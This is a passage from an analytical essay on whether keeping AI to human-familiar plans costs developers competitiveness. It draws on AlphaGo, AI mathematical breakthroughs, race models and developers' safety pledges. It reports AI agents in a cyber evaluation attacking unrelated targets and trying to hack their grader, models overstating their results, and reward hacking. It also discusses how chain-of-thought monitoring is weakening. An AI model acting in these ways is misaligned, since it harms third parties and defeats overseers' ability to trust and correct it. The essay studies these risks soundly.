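| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They called some of the ideas clever, and one described a good move as "not natural". The researchers acknowledge that the sample is tiny and that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. They had also discarded 97.6% of the candidate patterns when they tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn them from examples. The result shows that people can learn some machine discoveries, but these were chosen for being easy to teach.

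If people keep learning like this, restricting AI to familiar plans will reduce competitiveness less over time, because overseers will approve plans they would once have rejected. But someone has to find the new plans first. Go players could learn from AlphaGo because DeepMind let it play moves that no overseer had approved. A developer that restricted all its systems to familiar plans would have to learn from small trials or from competitors with fewer restrictions.

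### What an exact reward leaves out

When a reward is flawed, a strange plan that scores highly may just be exploiting the flaw. Go's reward has no such flaw, so a plan that scores highly must be good, as Farquhar and colleagues point out about Move 37. The 1,300-point rating gap between AlphaGo Zero and the best human players therefore measures the value of unfamiliar plans when the reward is correct.

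An AI can also practice a game millions of times without doing harm. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in its longer training run. A city can't try 29 million ambulance schemes, and a simulator would only help if it included everything that matters, such as where the crews restock their drugs. An AI that had to learn from a few expensive trials would find fewer brilliant plans, so restricting it to human-familiar ones would reduce its competitiveness less than Go suggests.

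But games could also make the loss of competitiveness look too small. Go players had clear feedback for centuries, since every game ends with a winner, and they still fell far short of the best play. City planners and company directors rarely find out how their other options would have turned out, so they may be even further from the best plans than Go players were, and less able to recognise such plans.

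## How far from human practice are AI's discoveries in mathematics and research?

Mathematics is closer than Go to the work people want from AI, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A correct proof is valuable even if it looks strange, so these results, like AlphaGo's Move 37, show what unfamiliar plans can achieve when the reward is accurate. For each result, it helps to ask separately whether people would have produced it, whether they would have endorsed the approach before seeing it work, and whether they could verify it afterwards. A plan that people could only verify afterwards isn't human-familiar in either of the first two senses.

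### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Formally, he thought that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for one fixed ε. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a checked and shortened proof, in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and comments from each of the nine mathematicians involved.

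Erdős had treated the points of the grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. OpenAI's model instead used an endless sequence of richer number systems, each more complicated than the last, then mapped the results onto the plane. The mathematics for building such a sequence dates from the 1960s.

Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But she says that nobody had any particular reason to assemble them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists what a mathematician would have needed: a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in more general number systems, and enough knowledge of a distant field to see that existing theory would complete the disproof. If a mathematician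 had an independent one-in-ten chance of meeting each requirement, one in 10,000 would have met all four, the same odds Google gave for a person playing Move 37.

The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it, which is close to measuring its distance from human practice. A hint of k bits picks out one direction from 2ᵏ, so without hints, experts would find a proof that needs ten bits of them about once in 1,000 attempts, or 6.9 nats. Some hints convey more information than their length suggests. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit to state, but it conveys 4.3 bits if experts gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false.

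Gowers guesses that experts would have needed fairly few hints to find the AI's unit distance proof. He thinks they would have needed quite a lot more to find the proof that the mathematicians Larry Guth and Nets Katz gave for a related Erdős problem. If he is right, Guth and Katz went further from ordinary practice than the AI did.

It is more doubtful that experts would have endorsed the model's approach. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample himself. He thought of letting the number systems grow more complicated, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and he made no progress. Will Sawin explains why an expert might have given up on it. The natural first step is to try a single richer number system, but any one of them gives essentially the bound Erdős already had. That calculation gives no reason to expect a sequence of them to do better, so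 an overseer who had done it would have had good reason to rate the next step lower.

Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and noticed that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. It moved quickly from idea to idea until it reached the crucial one, then worked through that one methodically. Shankar still considers the result a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one.

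### Known tools or new ideas?

Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Scientific American concluded from the same result that groundbreaking ideas were still beyond language models. In May, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested that such successes might be rare, since this one was a counterexample and used existing mathematics. After OpenAI solved ten more problems in August and the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September, Gasarch (2026) admitted in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that his suggestion "did not age well".

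Later counts support his change of mind. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report a similar share of counterexamples, 21%, for the 372 problems on which solutions or progress by an OpenAI model were announced in October.

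So AI can prove things as well as disprove them, but many of its methods are recognisable. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says one of his favourite techniques appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him as unrelated as they could be. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative". Gasarch suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that somebody already knew. If he is right, reusing old tools hardly distinguishes AI from people.

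The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is harder to explain this way. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. Under the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable helped find a map in three variables that meets this condition but that no polynomial map can undo.

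Terence Tao, who explained the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, gives simple properties that explain which terms appear in the map, but not their coefficients. It is therefore hard to say how close people were to finding the map. People would still have had little reason to refuse the attempt, because anyone can test a proposed map by computing a determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output.

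All these examples are successes, which limits what we can learn from them about where the best results lie. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it solved fewer than 10% of them (Fortnow 2026, *Open No More*). The rest may include the problems whose solutions are furthest from anything people have tried. Fortnow thinks P versus NP is this kind of problem. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that it will need new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, although he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

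### Would an overseer have approved the first steps?

Several results from October and November contradicted what most experts believed. They are a good test of approval-based training, which can teach a plan only if its early steps look promising to the overseer. Nobody asked experts to rate the early steps behind these results in advance, so what follows is inferred from what experts believed at the time.

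The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

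OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm replaces the exponent cn with a multiple of n · log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, whose core an internal Claude model had found ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Two companies' models reached a result that people had missed for 27 years, so the discovery probably wasn't a fluke.

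Gasarch's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) shows how experts justified beliefs of this kind. He drafted it about two years before publishing it, and it discusses two similar conjectures. The first says that no method can find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. The second sets a similar limit of n³ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network. Gasarch believed both, mainly because many people had tried to do better and failed, though he noted that this was not mathematical evidence.

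In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP conjectures, using a proof from an internal Anthropic model.

An overseer who shared these beliefs would probably have rated the first steps of any refutation low. Decades of failed attempts are good evidence about what people can do with the methods they have, but much weaker evidence about what is possible. An overseer's confidence may therefore be least reliable where human methods no longer produce progress.

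Matrix multiplication is a more mixed case. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to end up at 2. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25. An overseer hoping for 2 would have welcomed any step in that direction. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4...* (2026) describes OpenAI's November proof that the exponent can't go below 2.25. The same overseer would probably have dismissed the opening steps of that proof as an attempt to prove something false.

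An expert did approve the first steps in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November that he had found with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Requiring his approval at the start would not have slowed the work, but requiring it for every later step might have slowed or stopped it.

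An overseer can also approve an attempt without expecting it to succeed. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Suppose experts think a hypothesis has a 5% chance of being false, and that the AI has a 1% chance of refuting it if it is. One attempt in 2,000 would succeed, so at $1,000 an attempt, each refutation would cost $2 million on average. A research funder might well pay that. But this reasoning only justifies approving the attempt as a whole. In MONA with short steps, the overseer would rate each unpromising move separately, and the model would learn to avoid such moves. Longer steps would therefore lose fewer discoveries of this kind.

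An AI's users might lose little in practice by missing these refutations. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent for the three-number problem from 2 to 1.9992, which would save about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers if nothing else changed.

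In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released in early October. He expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood their new ideas. If he is right, the practical loss from restricting AI to human-familiar plans would appear years later and would not show up in a comparison of this year's products.

### How quickly people caught up

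People verified most of these results within days, often using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the Jacobian counterexample in a separate system, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

| Result | Verification | Shorter or clearer versions |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Mathematicians checked it by hand | Nine of them published a shorter, more general proof the same month |
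| Jacobian conjecture (20 July) | Lean checks appeared the same day | Tao published an explanation the next day |
| Three-number and shortest-path problems (October) | Two specialists worked through the model's proof | They simplified and strengthened it before publishing |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October) | OpenAI released a Lean proof with the result | Two researchers posted simpler proofs within two days |
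| Matrix multiplication (October) | OpenAI released a Lean proof with the result | Outside researchers re-proved it within two months |
| Riemann hypothesis (20 November) | Lean's community certified it the next day | A version about 220 times shorter appeared within five days |

Understanding the results took longer. Xu Yue (2026) reported in the newspaper *China Science Daily* that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the refutation completely unreadable. He and other researchers helped produce a clearer version before the release. They plan to write a proof that people can read in full, with meetings to review it continuing into 2027. Anthropic's paper on its own refutation is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". The original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish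 it.

People don't fully understand every human proof either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several famous ones, and that mathematicians sometimes have to trust the authors and other readers. But at least one person usually understands the argument in a human proof.

Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks the unit distance proof was fairly easy to verify because the final version was only a few pages long. He suspects people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer proof by hand.

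### What a proof checker makes possible

Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Human approval is a poor defence against this because people rate persuasive false proofs highly.

With a proof checker, nobody has to judge whether a proof is persuasive. People first write the theorem in the checker's language. The AI then supplies a proof in steps small enough for a program to test against fixed rules of logic, and the program rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on how unfamiliar the idea is to people. A failed proof does no damage, because nobody has to act on it to discover the failure. This is also why many developers felt able to drop KL penalties when an automatic check supplied the reward.

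People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If it doesn't, an AI can hack the reward by proving the wrong theorem. Four days after OpenAI's early-October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Szeider made this comparison for the later refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people can often check the statement even when they can't follow the proof.

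Only 42% of the early-October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs. The share of proofs that a computer can check should rise, because AI is also getting better at translating ordinary proofs into this form. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that such translation was changing mathematics.

A checker also doesn't show how an AI found its proof. A system could break into other people's computers to speed up its search and still submit a valid proof. Verification makes the result safe to accept, but people need other safeguards for what the system does while it is working.

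### Research that needs experiments

AI research has no proof checker, but developers can test a new training method by training a model with it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could invent such a method themselves.

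In this test, people had produced the most valuable plan, and the AI couldn't match it. Limiting the models to human-familiar methods could have eliminated at most the small gains they achieved. The models didn't find a strange and better method, though one may exist.

The contrast with mathematics is large, since a Claude Fable model had helped find the Jacobian counterexample less than three months earlier. The difference may be partly due to how long it takes to test an idea. A model working on a proof can try an idea, find the flaw and move on within seconds. To test a training method, it has to train another model, and random variation can hide a small improvement.

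The models' write-ups also overstated their results. An overseer who relied on those write-ups would have approved weak methods, so overseers of this kind of work need to check the experiments directly.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar distinction. It accepts that agents now make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify, but argues that AI research involves much more. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

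AI's best solution may be a familiar one, even where a program can measure success exactly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how a method called TTT-Discover produced a version of some AlphaFold code that was over 15% better than the best human versions. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The expert engineers who set the task described the strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". They could presumably have endorsed such a plan in advance, so a rule requiring their approval would have lost little of the gain.

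The same article contrasts this kind of improvement with deeper ones, and the examples it gives of deeper ones were made by people. One is Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's parameters during training. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

### Plans that no program can check

A proof checker needs an exact statement of success, and most plans in business and government don't have one. A program could test the moving-ambulance scheme against last year's calls, but it couldn't show whether the crews would resign after a winter of waiting in car parks.

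A plan's success also depends on facts that aren't in any program, including how people respond. A proved theorem stays true whatever people do, but a new tax may raise less than expected because people rearrange their affairs to avoid it, and a pricing strategy may stop working when a competitor copies it.

Engineering is somewhere in between. Software can test a bridge design against the laws of mechanics, but only for the loads and soil conditions that engineers have entered. If the real soil is softer than they assumed, the design can pass every test and the bridge can still fail.

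The final check on plans like these is to carry them out. In mathematics, people can safely ignore whether they would have endorsed an approach, because they can verify the result before anyone relies on it. But a company that accepts a strange ten-year strategy it can't endorse may have to wait most of that time to find out whether the strategy was right. Small trials can shorten the wait for some plans, but they help much less with a plan like pension reform, whose most important effects take decades to appear.

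## Will competition loosen the restriction where it matters most?

A company that can't test a ten-year strategy in advance has good reason to choose one it understands, but a competitor may gamble on one it doesn't. One argument is that such competition will remove the restriction to human-familiar plans first in the work where the restriction protects people most.

The argument starts from the idea that an AI has most to gain by departing from human practice in work that people do badly or slowly. In some of that work, including AI research, cyber operations, military planning and trading, an unfamiliar plan could also do unusually serious harm. The developer keeps most of the gain, while much of the harm falls on other people. Developers will therefore drop the restriction in these fields first, and those that hesitate will lose business to competitors.

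### A toy example

Suppose a developer sells AI agents for three kinds of work, and decides separately for each whether people must approve the agents' plans in advance. The invented figures below show, in millions of dollars, what the developer can expect from dropping that requirement for a year.

| Work | Gain to the developer | Harm to the developer | Harm to others | Developer's balance | Everyone's balance |
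|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 1 | 1 | +39 | +38 |
| Running payrolls | 5 | 10 | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| Cyber operations | 100 | 30 | 400 | +70 | −330 |

The developer and the public both do better if the developer drops the approval requirement for theorems and keeps it for payrolls. Their interests conflict over cyber operations, where dropping the requirement gains the developer $70 million but leaves everyone together $330 million worse off. The developer will drop it there first because that is where it profits most.

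It would keep the requirement if it expected to pay for more than 17.5% of the harm to others, because that would cost it over $70 million.

A careless competitor can also change the decision about payrolls. A start-up with no reputation to lose might expect dropping approval to do it only $2 million of harm, so it drops approval to save $5 million on reviewers. If its cheaper service would take $8 million of business from a developer that kept the requirement, that developer gains $13 million by dropping it too, because it keeps the business and also saves $5 million on reviewers. This is more than the $10 million of harm it expects, so it drops the requirement as well.

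The table leaves out benefits to others, so it misses cases where a developer could keep the restriction even though the public would be better off without it. For example, patients may gain far more from an unfamiliar drug than the company that sells it does, but a developer worried about lawsuits could still keep the restriction.

### Racing models and alignment taxes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

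Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety s. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s·e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when:

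s = µ / (e·n)

If this is 1 or more, every team chooses full safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

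The model fits conservatism if s measures how strictly a team keeps its AI to human-familiar plans. A large µ then means the restriction reduces capability only a little compared with the differences between teams. Halving that loss is like doubling µ, which lowers the three risks for two teams with an enmity of 1 to 0%, 33% and 42%. So whether developers will keep to conservatism depends partly on how much capability they lose by it.

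In this model, a disaster ruins the team that causes it as much as anyone else. Teams run the risk anyway because losing to a rival is also bad for them. In a bitter race, then, developers might cut safety even if they bore the full harm of a disaster.

In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. A team takes more risk when it knows it is weak, and a leader takes more when it knows a rival is close behind. This is not an argument against safety inspections, because the model doesn't include teams that can see and match each other's precautions.

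The model also has a single race with a single winner, while AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to one another. Kokotajlo points out that competition takes time to drive out careful systems. He is most worried about intense competition over price and performance, in which at least one AI that doesn't share human values will cut corners that others won't. But he thinks a small gain from cutting corners matters only when competition is extreme.

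Paul Christiano, whose approval-directed agents preceded MONA, treats the cost of safety as a tax. In a 2019 talk, he said that technical research can reduce the tax and that better incentives or agreements can make developers willing to pay it. For cyber operations in the toy example, research would shrink the $100 million that the developer gains by dropping approval, while incentives or agreements would raise the $30 million that it loses.

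### Are checkable tasks the safe ones?

Developers have relaxed the restriction most clearly in mathematics and coding, where many dropped the KL penalty. NAVER kept the penalty for training on human feedback. This pattern is similar to dropping the approval requirement for theorems and keeping it elsewhere, so it counts against the prediction that developers relax the restriction first where the danger is greatest.

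A program can check a break-in as easily as a proof, since the attacker either gets the file or doesn't. Trading is also easy to check, because the account shows its profit at the end of each day. Developers therefore have the same reason to relax the restriction for some of the most dangerous work as they do for mathematics. In both cases, the automatic check covers only the result.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

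Familiar plans may also protect people less in these fields than the argument implies. Human hackers already know how to cripple a hospital, and generals know how to destroy a city. An AI that copied them faithfully would surprise its user less often but be just as dangerous to its targets.

The claim that developers gain most where people are slow seems right, though the gain may come more from speed than from strange ideas. If a person took one minute to approve each of an agent's 1,000 steps, the job would take almost 17 hours longer. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) cites a researcher who concluded from the July break-in that agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without help from more AI. A developer could have another model approve the steps, but then the plans would be familiar to that model and perhaps not to any person.

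AI research shows how damaging such delays could be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that METR found the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. A rule that slowed this work would set Anthropic back considerably, even if every plan was one its engineers might have written.

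### What reward hacking costs the developer

The argument also assumes that much of the harm falls on people other than developers. Developers clearly bear some of it, since a customer who pays for a working program and gets one that only passes the tests may not come back.

The July break-in hurt OpenAI in ways that had little to do with the size of the damage. Amodei says that nobody came to harm and that the economic damage was minimal, but the Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Governments can also act before any court does. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

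These costs give developers a reason to prevent the kind of hack that makes headlines, but a weaker reason to prevent much larger disasters, because a company can lose no more than it has. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could pay for that, so most of the loss would fall on other people whatever a court decided.

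Developers can also fail to notice harm to their own business. In a forum debate about MONA, one participant imagined a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The programs fail more often once customers use them, but the developer attributes this to the difficulty of anticipating everything. It patches the failures one by one and never connects them to how it trained the agent.

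### Would anyone adopt MONA?

Companies may be more likely never to adopt approval-based training than to adopt it and later relax it. MONA's own developers don't recommend using it yet. A company gains nothing from preventing multi-step hacks until its agents commit them and patching them stops working.

A critic in the forum debate doubted that the moment would come soon enough to matter. The critic guessed that AI systems good enough to make safety research 20 times faster wouldn't have long-term reward hacks that nobody could see. If so, the critic argued, a company willing to give up some performance would do better to take other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible or limiting what an untrustworthy model could do. The critic would change this advice if MONA reduced capability very little, or if there were decent evidence of catastrophic hidden hacks that MONA prevented.

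A defender replied that a company could discover MONA's value without first seeing the hacks. It could train one coding agent with MONA and one without, then count how often each agent's code caused later bugs. If the MONA agent did better, the company would have a commercial reason to switch and would get the protection against catastrophe as a by-product. Both sides seemed to accept that competitive pressure might make the commercial reason decisive.

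This is plausible for coding, where a company can trace a bug to a particular line. It seems less likely for a business agent whose mistakes take years to appear.

Timing is a bigger problem. The defender expected a company's first attempt at MONA to go badly because the company wouldn't yet know how to produce useful approvals. A company that waits for hidden hacks to become a serious problem would then be comparing a clumsy version of MONA with a highly refined version of ordinary training. It would probably reject MONA even if a few years of practice could have made it competitive. Someone has to fund that practice before it has any commercial value, and a company in a close race has little reason to do so.

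Outsiders could press for the restriction if they knew enough about companies' training methods to link failures to long-term optimisation. The defender thought this would take a drastic increase in transparency, which conflicts with security and with keeping secrets from competitors.

### Readable reasoning

Developers face a similar choice over whether people can read a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which a person or another model can check for signs of misbehaviour. Keeping that reasoning readable makes a model easier to supervise but may reduce its performance, so developers' choices about it are evidence of what they will give up. Readable reasoning doesn't make a plan familiar, though, since a model can describe a very strange plan in plain English.

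*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint appeal by researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this readability an opportunity that might be fragile. The paper recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect readability.

OpenAI's Astra model tested that commitment in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make less of its thinking visible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its internal layers repeatedly. This saves computing, but part of the reasoning never appears in words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red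 lines.

OpenAI disputed the reporting. Pachocki and several colleagues said that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI gave up some efficiency for readability, though how much is unknown. The company also told reporters that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this wasn't intentional, according to Mills.

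Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about its competitors. They expected others to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Pachocki seems to share some of this fear. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

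Readability may decline even without competition. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that base models which predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make it easier for a model to control what its chain of thought reveals. The researchers accept that these measures are imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that improving the base model makes monitoring harder.

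The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

So OpenAI may have accepted a small loss of efficiency to keep reasoning readable, but fully preserving readability could mean holding back the base model itself. No leading developer is known to have done that for this reason. In the original argument, a company decides to drop a safeguard, but here ordinary improvements weaken the safeguard as a side effect. A KL penalty could weaken similarly as base policies learn more from text that other AI systems wrote.

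### What developers have agreed to pay

Some companies have said they will put safety ahead of performance. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement would reduce capability in a way customers would notice. However, THE Journal, a technology magazine, reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

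Anthropic has already postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and has moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom" very real, and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission.

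*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

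Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the next one. Lifland expects more from this promise, estimating that if Anthropic kept it while AI research became automated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models had to come first, which he calls optimistic, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

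Outsiders can't easily tell how much the six-week pause set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be egregious and that someone inside the company would expose it.

Even a genuine delay is weak evidence of whether a developer would accept conservatism. A delay makes a company less date-competitive, but only temporarily. A rule that keeps an agent to human-familiar plans could lower its performance on every task for as long as the rule lasts, so a company might accept a delay but refuse the rule.

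Even a company that cares about the public may keep racing. Another commenter used a rough calculation to explain why Anthropic refuses to stop alone. Suppose the company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe by its own estimate. Every company in the race can believe this about itself at once, and each would keep going for unselfish reasons. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such beliefs would act much like enmity.

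Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is a "race to the top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from several candidates. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

This can work for practices that people can see, such as publishing risk reports. It would work less well for the strength of a KL penalty or the length of an optimisation horizon, which companies tend to keep secret. Anthropic had METR's report on its research redacted before publication. White told the committee that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to verify. A company that quietly loosened its approval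 rules would lose few job candidates over it.

Many people inside these companies think competition keeps them from slowing down on their own. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories, who include Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They are asking for a rule that would bind them too, which suggests that competition is more than a convenient excuse for companies that don't want to slow down.

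When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within the day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that train most AI models, had dissented two days earlier, according to Parekh. Until someone enforces a slowdown, companies give up very little by supporting one.

### What rules and liability would have to cover

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to the newsletter Transformer. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

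| Proposal | What it would add | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator and evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
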